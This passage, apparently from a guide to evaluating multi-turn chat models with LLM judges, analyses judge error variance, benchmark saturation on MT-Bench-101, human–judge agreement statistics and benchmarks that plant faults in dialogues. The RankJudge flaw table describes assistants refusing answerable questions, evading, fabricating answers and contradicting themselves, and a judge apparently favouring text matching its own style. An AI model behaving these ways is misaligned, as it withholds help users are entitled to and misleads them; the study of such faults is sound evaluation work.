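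*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) analyses all the language models together, using a statistical model that accounts for groups of related questions. The simplest version assumes that one estimate of how much groups vary applies to all of them. This may not suit MT-Bench-101, because the turns in a separate-input dialogue share one instruction, while those in a content-confusion dialogue are meant to have different answers. The paper recommends checking the result against Miller's formula, which doesn't need this assumption.

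### More dialogues don't cancel a judge's preferences

All of these methods treat the judge as fixed. If a judge favors one model's style, adding dialogues only measures that preference more precisely. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimates how much uncertainty the choice of judge adds. In the study, 14 models, each with three different prompts, answered questions from MT-Bench and other benchmarks. Nine judges then scored the replies three times each on a scale from 0 to 5.

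Anand divides the error in a comparison into parts. With $Q$ questions, $J$ judges and $R$ gradings of each reply by each judge, the error variance $V$ of a model's score is

$$V = \frac{V_{\text{question}}}{Q} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{V_{\text{both}}}{QJ} + \frac{V_{\text{random}}}{QJR}$$

The first term accounts for questions that happen to suit a model, the second for judges that happen to favour it, the third for judges that favour it on particular questions, and the last for random variation between gradings. The second term doesn't depend on the number of questions, so with one judge the error variance never falls below $V_{\text{judge}}$, however many questions the benchmark has. The smallest difference between two models that an evaluator can reliably detect is about $1.96\sqrt{2V}$.

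With MT-Bench's 80 questions and one judge, the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points on a 0–5 scale, or nearly a full point on the benchmark's own 1–10 scale. Anand found 17 improvements on MT-Bench in published papers, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, and all were too small to detect. Resampling only the questions would have hidden this, because it gave margins 1.3 to 2.8 times too small across the four question sets.

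The nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, which increased disagreement. Excluding these two and a duplicate of another judge made the scores considerably more reliable, so the true threshold for a good current judge is probably lower than 0.54. The threshold also applies to claims that a model is better according to judges in general. Someone who claims only that GPT-4.1 scores Qwen3-Max higher than Gemma-4-31B doesn't need to allow for differences between judges, but few readers would be interested in that claim.

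Nobody has made the same estimate for MT-Bench-101. Its 1,388 dialogues reduce the error from the choice of questions much more than MT-Bench's 80 do, but they don't reduce the error from the choice of judge. Given that error, the preference-training results of +0.16, +0.10 and −0.06 look very small. Two versions of one model may be similar enough for a judge's preferences to cancel out, but that needs testing.

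Comparing replies directly reduces the problem. When Anand had four judges choose between each model's reply and one by GPT-4o-mini, the judges agreed so well on which models were better that one judge was enough for a reliable ranking. This part of the study covered only 11 models after incomplete data were removed, and a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points, so showing the replies in only one order can produce a gap larger than a typical published improvement.

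Judging each pair in both orders removes most of that bias, but a pairwise test still needs a large sample. With 500 questions and one judge, the smallest detectable difference was 10.1 percentage points. A pairwise test of two similar models is therefore useful only if evaluators have enough dialogues to detect the size of difference they care about.

### When nearly every model scores above 9

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures this by comparing the range of the top scores with their measurement uncertainty. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had low saturation in that study because its top models were 11.4 points apart. The mathematics test MATH-500 was highly saturated.

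MT-Bench-101 now belongs with the saturated tests. In *UniDial-EvalKit*, nine models from 2025 and 2026 scored as follows under the minimum rule, with GPT-4.1 as judge:

| Model | Score out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 93.62 | 92.96–94.30 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 93.43 | 92.81–94.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.23 | 92.61–93.89 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.62 | 91.95–93.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.17 | 90.38–92.04 |
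| Kimi-K2.5 | 90.77 | 89.95–91.58 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 89.98 | 89.13–90.83 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 89.32 | 88.51–90.16 |
| GLM-5 | 85.47 | 84.54–86.50 |

The toolkit also calculates a score for how well each benchmark separates models. Scores above 0.4 indicate strong separation, and scores below 0.2 indicate very little. MT-Bench-101 scored 0.03, the lowest of seven benchmarks, and Multi-IF scored 0.40. The top three models on MT-Bench-101 are within 0.4 points of each other, well inside the margin of error.

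Even the differences at the bottom of the table may have little to do with conversation. The toolkit limited each output to 1,024 tokens. The four lowest-ranked models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GLM-5, all ran in a mode that reasons before answering, which may have used up tokens they needed for their replies. Qwen3-Max also used this mode and came first, so the limit didn't hurt every model. But when the researchers raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for Qwen-3.6-27B and turned reasoning on, its score rose from 93.43 to 94.96. If all nine models had a higher limit, their scores might be even closer together.

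These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 8.86 from 2024, because the judge is different and the toolkit averages over all dialogues, while Bai and colleagues give each task equal weight. The table does show that the benchmark is no longer difficult, even with the strict minimum rule.

Saturation also makes a profile of a model's abilities harder to trust, because small random differences can reorder models that are almost tied on a task. In the toolkit's results, models that ranked high on format rephrasing tended to rank low on general reasoning, with a correlation of −0.54. The researchers took this as a sign that the tasks measure different skills. But with nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, and this was the most negative correlation among 78 pairs of tasks.

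Anand found much the same on older benchmarks. Among ten current frontier models, differences between the models explained only 2.8 per cent of the variation in MT-Bench scores. One judge would put neighbouring models in the top ten in the wrong order 45 to 49 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance.

MT-Bench-101 costs little to run and is still useful for finding weaknesses in a small model that fails many of its dialogues. To choose between leading models, an evaluator needs harder conversations, such as those of Ye and colleagues, where the best model met every requirement in fewer than half of its replies.

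## Checking the judge against human raters

To find out whether a judge grades conversations as people would, evaluators have people grade some of the same replies. In the studies behind both MT-Bench and MT-Bench-101, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. A closer look at the figures makes this result much less convincing as evidence that the judge is at least as good as a person.

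### How to run the comparison

1. Draw replies from every task, from early and late turns, and from both strong and weak models. A purely random sample may contain very few replies from the smaller tasks, or very few bad ones.
2. Give at least three people the same history, reply and rubric as the judge. Hide the name of the model, the judge's score and the other people's ratings.
3. Measure how far the people agree with one another. If they often disagree, the rubric may be unclear, or several scores may be reasonable.
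4. Compare the judge with each person separately and then with their majority verdict, and report both results.

*Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of AI systems that refine hypotheses, followed most of this procedure. Two experts worked from the exact prompt the judge received and couldn't see each other's labels or the judge's. The researchers compared the experts with each other, each expert with the judge, and the judge with a consensus label that counted an error only if both experts had flagged it. This standard is cautious, but it penalises a judge for catching a real error that one expert missed.

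The sample has to be larger than many evaluators expect. If a judge agrees with people on a share $p$ of $n$ dialogues, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the judge and human raters agree about 87 per cent of the time, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 44 dialogues. Doing this for each of the thirteen tasks in MT-Bench-101 would take about 570 dialogues, or nearly 2,900 ratings if five raters score each dialogue.

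### Agreement rate, kappa and rank correlation

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because raters who both give the same verdict most of the time will often agree by accident. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both raters kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random, then

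$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a person and a judge each sort 100 replies into good and poor:

| | Judge says good | Judge says poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says good | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Person says poor | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 90 per cent of the replies. But each of them calls 95 per cent good, so chance alone would produce an agreement rate of $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and

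$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

The judge rated good all five replies that the person rated poor. A judge that called every reply good would have agreed with the person 95 per cent of the time. If the person had rated half the replies poor, and the judge had agreed on 45 good and 45 poor ones, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

A low kappa doesn't prove that a judge is bad, though. If this judge had caught just two of the five poor replies, kappa would have risen to 0.29. A sample with so few poor replies provides little evidence of whether the judge can recognise them, so evaluators should publish the whole table with the kappa.

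Ordinary kappa also counts a disagreement between 8 and 9 as heavily as one between 1 and 9. Weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements less, which suits a ten-point scale better. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two raters.

Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the replies in the same order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of reply $i$, and there are $n$ replies without ties, Spearman's version is

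$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a person scores three replies 6, 4 and 2 and the judge scores them 9, 8 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the two never give the same score. Developers can use such a judge to rank models, but not to decide whether a model is good enough to release.

### MT-Bench: 58 people and about 3,000 votes

Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions. Each person compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better answer or a tie, first for the opening turn and then for the second. The answers came from six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. The instructions resembled the prompt given to the GPT-4 judge, and people could look at a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions.

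| Who is compared | Turn 1, with ties | Turn 2, with ties | Turn 1, without ties | Turn 2, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% | 66% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 scoring replies singly, and a person | 60% | 59% | 85% | 84% |
| Two people | 63% | 67% | 81% | 82% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The well-known figure of over 80 per cent agreement between GPT-4's pairwise verdicts and human votes leaves out ties. For the first turn, this excludes 484 of 1,343 comparisons. In those 484, GPT-4, the person or both had declared a tie, and the published percentages imply that both did so only about a third of the time. They used ties differently, since the instructions asked people to use the tie button sparingly, whereas GPT-4's ties included every case in which it changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

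Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look as good as a strong one. In the test of position bias, Claude-v1 usually changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Yet it agreed with people on 85 per cent of first turns without ties, the same as GPT-4. With ties included, it agreed on only 54 per cent. Fewer than half of its comparisons with people were free of ties, so its 85 per cent was based on far fewer verdicts than GPT-4's. Without ties, the two judges agreed with each other in 94 per cent of cases, more often than either agreed with people.

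The overall agreement rate depends on which models a study compares. When two models were about equally good, GPT-4 and people agreed on roughly 70 per cent of the non-tied votes. When one was much better, they agreed on nearly all. A high average from a study with many unevenly matched pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would distinguish two versions of the same model.

In the study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters almost equally often on first and second turns. In a smaller set of votes by the researchers themselves, excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched theirs on 92 per cent of first turns and 88 per cent of second turns. This might mean that follow-up questions are harder for GPT-4 to judge, but with only about 200 votes per turn, the difference could easily be chance. Both comparisons stop at the second turn, so they don't test agreement on longer conversations.

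### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Zheng and colleagues use an example to explain why the human agreement rate is easy for a judge to exceed. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the human agreement rate is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, a rate of two thirds.

An LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it understands the answers no better than people do as a group. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular of two answers with probability $p$. Two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.9, people agree with each other 82 per cent of the time and with the judge 90 per cent of the time. The judge's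 rate is higher because its choices don't vary with the off days and unusual tastes that affect individuals.

These numbers are very close to those in the study. With ties excluded, individual people agreed with the human majority 90 per cent of the time on the first turn and 91 per cent on the second. GPT-4's 85 per cent is higher than the rate at which two people agreed with each other, but lower than a judge could have achieved by always siding with the majority. With ties included, GPT-4 is much further behind, at 66 per cent against 81 and 83 per cent. These ceilings are somewhat too high, because each person's own vote helped decide the majority, but they are a better standard than the agreement between two people.

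The raters weren't fully blind either. Whenever they disagreed with GPT-4, they were shown its verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. They judged it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 per cent. This could mean that GPT-4's explanation pointed out something they had missed, or that it persuaded them by sounding confident. They weren't asked to reconsider votes that matched GPT-4's, so the exercise could reveal human errors but not those GPT-4 shared. Seeing the verdicts may also have influenced how people voted on later questions. It would have been safer to collect all the votes before showing any verdicts.

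### MT-Bench-101: five experts and 100 dialogues

Bai and colleagues randomly selected 100 dialogues and asked five experts to score each one as a whole from 1 to 10, based on whether the replies met the task's requirements. The researchers used the experts' majority score as the human rating.

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The experts with one another | 80% |
| GPT-4, full method, and the experts | 87% |
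| GPT-4 without scoring guidelines, and the experts | 77% |
| GPT-4 with the mean of the turn scores in place of the minimum, and the experts | 75% |

Bai and colleagues describe the 87 per cent as "even surpassing" the agreement among the experts, but its margin of error is roughly 7 points, as large as the lead itself. A real lead of that size still wouldn't make GPT-4 a better judge than an expert. If there are only two possible verdicts and two people agree 80 per cent of the time, a judge that always gave the more popular verdict would agree with a random person about 89 per cent of the time.

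The sample is far too small to check the tasks separately. It averages 7.7 dialogues per task, and a random draw would include only about five for general reasoning on average. With eight dialogues, the margin of error on 87 per cent would be more than 20 points. GPT-4 could judge format changes very well and clarifying questions poorly, and still get the same overall figure. The experts also scored whole dialogues, so the study doesn't check GPT-4's scores for individual turns.

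The meaning of the percentages is also unclear. Bai and colleagues take their definition of agreement from MT-Bench, where raters chose from only three verdicts. On a ten-point scale, agreement could mean the same score, scores within a point of each other, or scores in the same band, and the paper doesn't specify which. Experts would be very unlikely to give exactly the same score 80 per cent of the time unless nearly all the dialogues deserved a 9 or 10. Five experts may not produce a majority score at all, for example if they score a dialogue 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8.

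The definition of agreement matters when comparing the minimum with the mean. The minimum of whole numbers is always whole, but the mean of 9, 9 and 8 is 8.67, a score no expert could have given. If agreement meant an exact match and the means weren't rounded, the mean would have matched the experts less often for arithmetical reasons alone. The drop from 87 per cent with the minimum to 75 per cent with the mean is therefore weak evidence that people judge a dialogue by its worst turn. The drop to 77 per cent without scoring guidelines isn't affected by this problem, but it is about as large as the margin of error would be for two separate samples of 100. Since both methods scored the same dialogues, the true margin may be smaller.

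Fleiss' kappa gives GPT-4 a much smaller lead:

| Raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| The five experts | 0.672 |
| The experts and GPT-4 together | 0.676 |
| GPT-4 and each expert, averaged | 0.681 |
| GPT-4 and the experts' majority | 0.699 |

The 0.676 again mostly reflects agreement among the experts, because ten of the fifteen pairs in a group of six raters consist of two experts. The 0.699 benefits from the use of a majority verdict, which is less erratic than any one expert's. The fairest comparison is therefore 0.681 against 0.672, and a difference of 0.009 is negligible with 100 dialogues.

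The kappas are also hard to reconcile with the percentages. For the experts, 80 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.672 imply chance agreement of about 39 per cent. If chance agreement were similar for GPT-4, its 87 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.79, well above any reported value. The percentages and kappas therefore probably measure agreement in different ways. By kappa, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a good result for a judge from 2024 but doesn't show that GPT-4 surpassed them.

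### When nearly every dialogue gets top marks

A high agreement rate can mean little when all the dialogues are good, as a newer study shows. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants give emotional support to 18 invented users whose conversations span many months. GPT-4o played the user and also judged each dialogue, rating it from 1 to 5 for long-term memory, personalisation and emotional support.

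The researchers compared the judge's ratings of two versions of Mistral-24B with human ratings. One version had all the earlier conversations in its input, and the other retrieved the most relevant ones. The comparison covered 50 answers to questions, 40 summaries and 30 dialogue examples.

| Material | Version of Mistral-24B | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Full history | 0.72 | 0.73 |
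| | Retrieval | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | Full history | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| | Retrieval | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Dialogues | Full history | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Retrieval | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The judge had reference texts for the answers and summaries but not for the dialogues, which may be one reason agreement on dialogues was lower. But the fall in kappa from 0.57 with the full history to 0.19 with retrieval has another cause. The judge and the people gave exactly the same rating 70 per cent of the time for the full-history version and 86.7 per cent for the retrieval version, so kappa fell even though agreement rose, as in the table of good and poor replies.

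Chen and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because people gave most of the dialogues the highest rating. They are surely right, since the judge also gave the retrieval version an average of 4.90 out of 5 on all three qualities across the benchmark. In a sample of 30, 86.7 per cent agreement means 26 matches, so four disagreements were enough to bring kappa down to 0.19.

They also conclude that the judge captures "meaningful distinctions" between dialogues. The results for the full-history version partly support this. Those for the retrieval version don't, because there were hardly any distinctions to capture, so a judge that gave every dialogue a 5 might have matched the human raters just as often.

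The researchers could have run a better test with dialogues they already had. When Mistral-24B had no access to earlier conversations, the judge gave it an average of only 1.42 for memory. Having people rate some of those dialogues too would have shown whether they and the judge agree on what a bad dialogue looks like. The sample would also need dialogues of middling quality, because telling a 1 from a 5 is easy and would inflate agreement, as the lopsided pairs in MT-Bench do. If middling dialogues are hard to find, evaluators can add flaws to good ones.

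### When several ratings are reasonable

We have so far treated disagreement between raters as noise around a correct score. That makes sense for questions with one right answer, such as how many ways there are to choose two books from a shelf, but less sense when a reply can reasonably be judged either way. Suppose the daughter planning the trip to Porto asks for the best viewpoint, and the assistant first asks whether she would mind a taxi ride. One rater passes the reply because her answer affects the recommendation. Another fails it because the assistant could have suggested a nearby viewpoint straight away. Both may accept that the other has a point.

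*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters must choose one verdict even though they find more than one reasonable. Suppose every rater, and the judge too, considers both "pass" and "fail" reasonable for a reply. If the raters all choose "pass" and the judge chooses "fail", the agreement rate is zero even though their assessments are the same. Conversely, a rater who is certain that a reply passes and a judge that finds both verdicts reasonable may both answer "pass", which looks like perfect agreement.

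The remedy is to let raters select every verdict they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option for cases where both verdicts apply. In simulations, a task with a "maybe" option and one rating per item was as good for choosing a judge as a task with three ratings per item but no "maybe". Collecting three ratings instead of one also helped more than changing the measure of agreement. With only one rating per item, the simulated decision differed from that of the whole population of raters on 30 per cent of items.

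Guerdan and colleagues also tested five commercial models as judges of toxic online comments. People had labelled the comments, but the data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option. The researchers didn't know how many of the people who chose this option would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions. Under every assumption, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the majority label most often. Claude was the right choice if up to 20 per cent would have accepted "toxic". At 30 per cent, its decisions about which comments to remove matched people's in 55 per cent of cases, while Mistral Small's matched in 84 per cent. Choosing by agreement with the majority label, the usual method, therefore picked a judge whose match rate was 34 per cent lower.

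In this example, Mistral Small matched only 6 per cent of people's decisions under the first assumption and all of them under the last. This would happen if it called nearly every comment toxic and the assumptions gradually made that correct, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The experiment shows that hidden ambiguity can change which judge looks best, but not how often this happens in practice. It also used single comments. Ambiguity is probably at least as common in dialogue, especially when rating interactivity, but the size of its effect there is unknown.

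Evaluators can ask each rater for a range instead of a single score. If raters would give a clarifying question anything from 5 to 8, a judge's score of 7 is acceptable but a 2 isn't. Evaluators can also run the judge several times and compare the spread of its scores with the spread of people's. If some people give a reply a 3 and others give it a 9, a judge that always gives it a 7 is fairly close to their average, but its scores don't show that many people disliked the reply.

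### Correcting scores for known judge errors

Once evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can adjust its results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to do this for pass-or-fail verdicts, using a calibration set of replies labelled by both people and the judge. The adjustment needs the judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, which is the share of good replies it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, which is the share of bad replies it fails.

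If $\theta$ is the true share of good replies, the judge passes $\theta q_1$ of the total correctly and $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ by mistake. Setting the sum equal to the observed pass rate $p$ and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge passes 720 of a model's 1,000 replies. People then label another 200 of its replies and find 140 good and 60 bad. The judge had passed 126 of the 140 good ones and failed 42 of the 60 bad ones, so $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. The corrected pass rate is

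$$\theta = \frac{0.72 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.42}{0.6} = 0.70$$

The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. They cancel less for a weaker model. If the judge passes 60 per cent of that model's replies, the same formula gives 50 per cent. The gap between the two models is therefore 20 points, not the 12 in the raw scores. An error-prone judge makes models look more alike than they are, in this case by multiplying the true gap by $q_0 + q_1 - 1 = 0.6$.

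The corrected score is less precise than the raw one because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. The raw 72 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the corrected 70 per cent has one of about 9. Even testing an unlimited number of replies would only reduce the corrected score's margin to about 8 points. The 200 human labels alone would also have given 70 per cent, with a margin of about 6 points. If people have already labelled a random sample of a model's replies, this correction adds nothing for that model. It saves work only when evaluators apply the same calibration to many models.

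But the judge may not make the same mistakes with every model. Suppose two models should both pass 70 per cent of the time, but the judge catches 70 per cent of the first model's bad replies and only 60 per cent of the second's, because the second's are more convincing. The raw pass rates are 72 per cent for the first model and 75 per cent for the second. Correcting both with the first model's calibration gives 70 and 75 per cent, which increases the false gap from 3 points to 5.

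*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem and recommends that evaluators state whether they used the same calibration for all models, and justify it if they did. It also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. When comparing two models, evaluators should check whether the judge is equally accurate on both. If it isn't, each model needs its own calibration set. The paper adds that even a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied, as the leading models on MT-Bench-101 now are.

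The formula doesn't directly fit scores from 1 to 10, but a simpler method called prediction-powered inference does. It takes the judge's average over all the dialogues and adds people's average score minus the judge's on a random sample. If the judge averages 8.1 over all 1,388 dialogues in MT-Bench-101, and on a random sample of 100 it averages 8.2 while people average 7.6, the corrected score is $8.1 + (7.6 - 8.2) = 7.5$.

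Guerdan and colleagues point out that this method treats a single human rating as the right answer for each item. That is reasonable for maths, but when users rate proactive interaction, one may give an 8 where another gives a 3, so the method moves the judge's scores towards the raters' tastes.

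## Judge errors in long conversations

A judge and a person can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose two assistants each plan the Porto trip over six turns, and only one recommends the Clérigos Tower. The judge correctly prefers the other assistant, but explains that the first one said too little about restaurants. This verdict would count as a success in an agreement rate or a kappa. But the judge has missed the problem with the tower's stairs, so it may well choose wrongly between two conversations with equally good restaurant advice. A developer who reads the explanation will also try to fix the restaurant advice instead of the tower recommendation.

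A judge can get credit for detecting faults it had no way of seeing. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the logs of a simulated customer-support agent. Four types of fault changed what the agent did but left its final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply still flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the type. It could not have detected them, because the fault-free runs ended in the same replies. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of fault-free runs the judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags, so that a judge that flags 60 per cent of both scores zero.

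Showing the judge the whole log helped, but its instructions mattered too. When it had to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs, a difference of 100 percentage points between the two flagging rates. When it saw every step but had to assess only the reply, the difference was 69 points. These were agent logs, not conversations, but the same difference can be calculated for any test with planted faults.

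### Planting one flaw in one turn

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether a judge can find the fault in a conversation and also pick the better of two conversations. They build each test item in five steps.

1. They choose a document, a type of user and one of seven flaws. The documents are machine-learning papers, biomedical research abstracts and companies' annual reports. Users may be sceptical, misinformed or vague, for example, or may jump between topics.
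2. GPT-5.5 plans and writes two conversations about the document. One contains the chosen flaw in exactly one turn. In the other, the user creates a similar opportunity for the flaw, but the assistant handles it well.
3. GPT-5.5 then checks the pair, this time knowing which flaw should appear and where.
4. The judge reads the document and both conversations. It names the better conversation, the flawed turn in the other one, and the type of flaw.
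5. The judge gets credit only if all three answers are right.

If $y^*$, $r^*$ and $t^*$ are the correct verdict, turn and type, and $\hat{y}$, $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{t}$ are the judge's answers, its score on a pair is

$$c = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y^* \wedge \hat{r} = r^* \wedge \hat{t} = t^*]$$

which is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. Guessing the verdict succeeds half the time. Guessing all three answers for a three-turn conversation succeeds once in $2 \times 3 \times 7 = 42$ attempts.

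The two conversations are written separately so that the judge has to assess both. Copying a good conversation and spoiling one reply would have been simpler, but the judge could then find the flaw just by looking for where the two texts differ. The flawed reply also has to match the other replies in tone and length.

Tang and colleagues drew their first list of flaws from earlier research, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for gaps in it, based on samples from MT-Bench and MT-Bench-101. The table shows how many pairs of each type passed the checks and filters.

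| Flaw | What the assistant does in the flawed turn | Pairs generated | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Subtly contradicts something it said correctly earlier | 132 | 88 |
| Evasion | Sounds informative but avoids the central question | 165 | 108 |
| Disorganisation | Buries the answer in a muddled reply | 174 | 30 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document doesn't contain | 180 | 104 |
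| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a rule the user set early on, such as skipping the methods | 147 | 79 |
| Missing clarification | Picks one reading of an ambiguous question without asking | 231 | 103 |
| Needless refusal | Says it can't answer although the document has the answer | 171 | 140 |

Only self-contradiction and forgotten instructions, which make up 167 of the 652 pairs (about a quarter), always require the judge to compare a reply with earlier turns. A judge can often recognise the other flaws from a single exchange and the document, so a high score is weaker evidence of careful reading across turns than it appears.

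### From 1,200 pairs to 652

The three automatic checks removed 379 of the 1,200 generated pairs. A coherence check of the plans removed 6, for instance because the planned user would never ask a question that could bring out the flaw. An adherence check removed 163 because the flaw was missing or in the wrong turn, or the conversations otherwise departed from the plan. A grounding check then compared each factual claim with the document and removed 210 pairs with unsupported claims outside the flawed turn.

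Disorganisation was by far the hardest flaw to plant, and 130 of its 174 pairs failed the adherence check. The assistant has to give the right facts in a bad order. If the order is only slightly bad, there is no flaw to find, but too much rewriting may drop or distort a fact and create a different flaw.

Tang and colleagues next removed 118 pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, since these don't help to rank judges. That left 703. They checked 120 of them by hand and removed 17 (14 per cent) because the labels were wrong or more than one type of flaw could fit. Eleven of the 17 were missing-clarification pairs. They then dropped the hardest 5 per cent of the remaining pairs (34) because the faulty labels seemed to be concentrated there.

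That last step is less well supported than it looks. The auditors could see the judges' answers and were told to start with pairs the judges had missed or disagreed on and to skim those the judges got right, so they were more likely to find faults in hard pairs. The paper is also inconsistent about the sample. In the main text it is random, but in the appendix it comes from pairs already suspected of being faulty. If it was random, about 83 of the 583 unaudited pairs would be faulty too, and removing 34 would still leave roughly 50 among the final 652. If the auditors looked mainly at suspicious pairs, fewer would remain.

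### Results for 21 judges

Tang and colleagues rate judges and pairs on one scale, borrowed from the Elo system for chess players. A judge "wins" against a pair by getting all three answers right. If the judge has rating $R_j$ and the pair has rating $R_q$, the estimated chance of a win is

$$P(c = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_q - R_j)/400}}$$

Each additional 400 rating points multiplies a judge's odds of success by ten. The best and worst judges were 1,197 points apart, so their odds on the same pair differ by a factor of about 1,000. The last column applies the formula to a pair rated 1500.

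| Rank | Judge | Rating, with 95% margin | Estimated success on a pair rated 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 ± 80 | 93% |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 1867 ± 65 | 89% |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1724 ± 49 | 78% |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 ± 49 | 77% |
| 6 | Gemma-4-31B | 1695 ± 47 | 75% |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 ± 43 | 51% |
| 16 | GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 ± 37 | 29% |
| 21 | gpt-oss-20b | 762 ± 45 | 1% |

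These models predate the releases of autumn 2026, so the ranking won't help in choosing among the newest ones. But it shows that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it judges. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, judged much better than Opus 4.7 and cost less than a tenth as much per pair as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One pair of conversations about a Monsanto annual report shows what the strict scoring adds. The user asks how the company's two businesses are connected through their risks. In the second turn of the worse conversation, the assistant evades the question by listing plausible risks without explaining how they work. Seventeen of the 21 judges preferred the better conversation, but four of those 17 placed the failure in the wrong turn. GPT-5.5 preferred the worse conversation and judged the second turn of the better one to be evasive, so two of its three answers, "turn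 2" and "evasion", matched the key by coincidence.

All 21 judges chose evasion for this pair, but that means little for the weaker ones, which chose it for most pairs. Evasion accounts for about 17 per cent of the flaws in the benchmark, and judges at the bottom of the ranking overused it by up to 41.6 percentage points. They named missing clarification about 15 points less often than they should have, and needless refusal about 18 points less often. These two flaws make up 16 and 21 per cent of the pairs, so the weakest judges hardly ever named them. The prompt already included an instruction not to default to the most common or obvious category.

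In some of these mistakes, the judge found the flaw but gave it the wrong label. In one conversation, an assistant says it can't tell from a paper whether a training procedure updates certain variables, although the paper says the procedure doesn't update them. gpt-oss-20b picked the right conversation and the right turn but labelled the refusal "evasion", which is understandable. When Tang and colleagues ignored the type of flaw and ranked the judges again, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the original, so weak judges were also worse at finding the flaw.

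### When the judge wrote the dialogues

GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, and it ranked second as a judge. To test whether judging its own conversations gave it an advantage, Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a new set from the same sources, which yielded 107 usable pairs. On the new set, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first, and the order of the 19 judges that had written neither set barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98.

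Tang and colleagues describe this as self-preference. The usual explanation, that a judge favours its own text, doesn't fit here because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. A more likely reason is that a model recognises a behaviour such as evasion more easily when the example follows its own idea of that behaviour. Whatever the cause, a test of judges can't fairly include the model that wrote the test.

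Bai and colleagues ran no such check on MT-Bench-101, where GPT-4 was also both author and judge.

### Four new prompts for one judge

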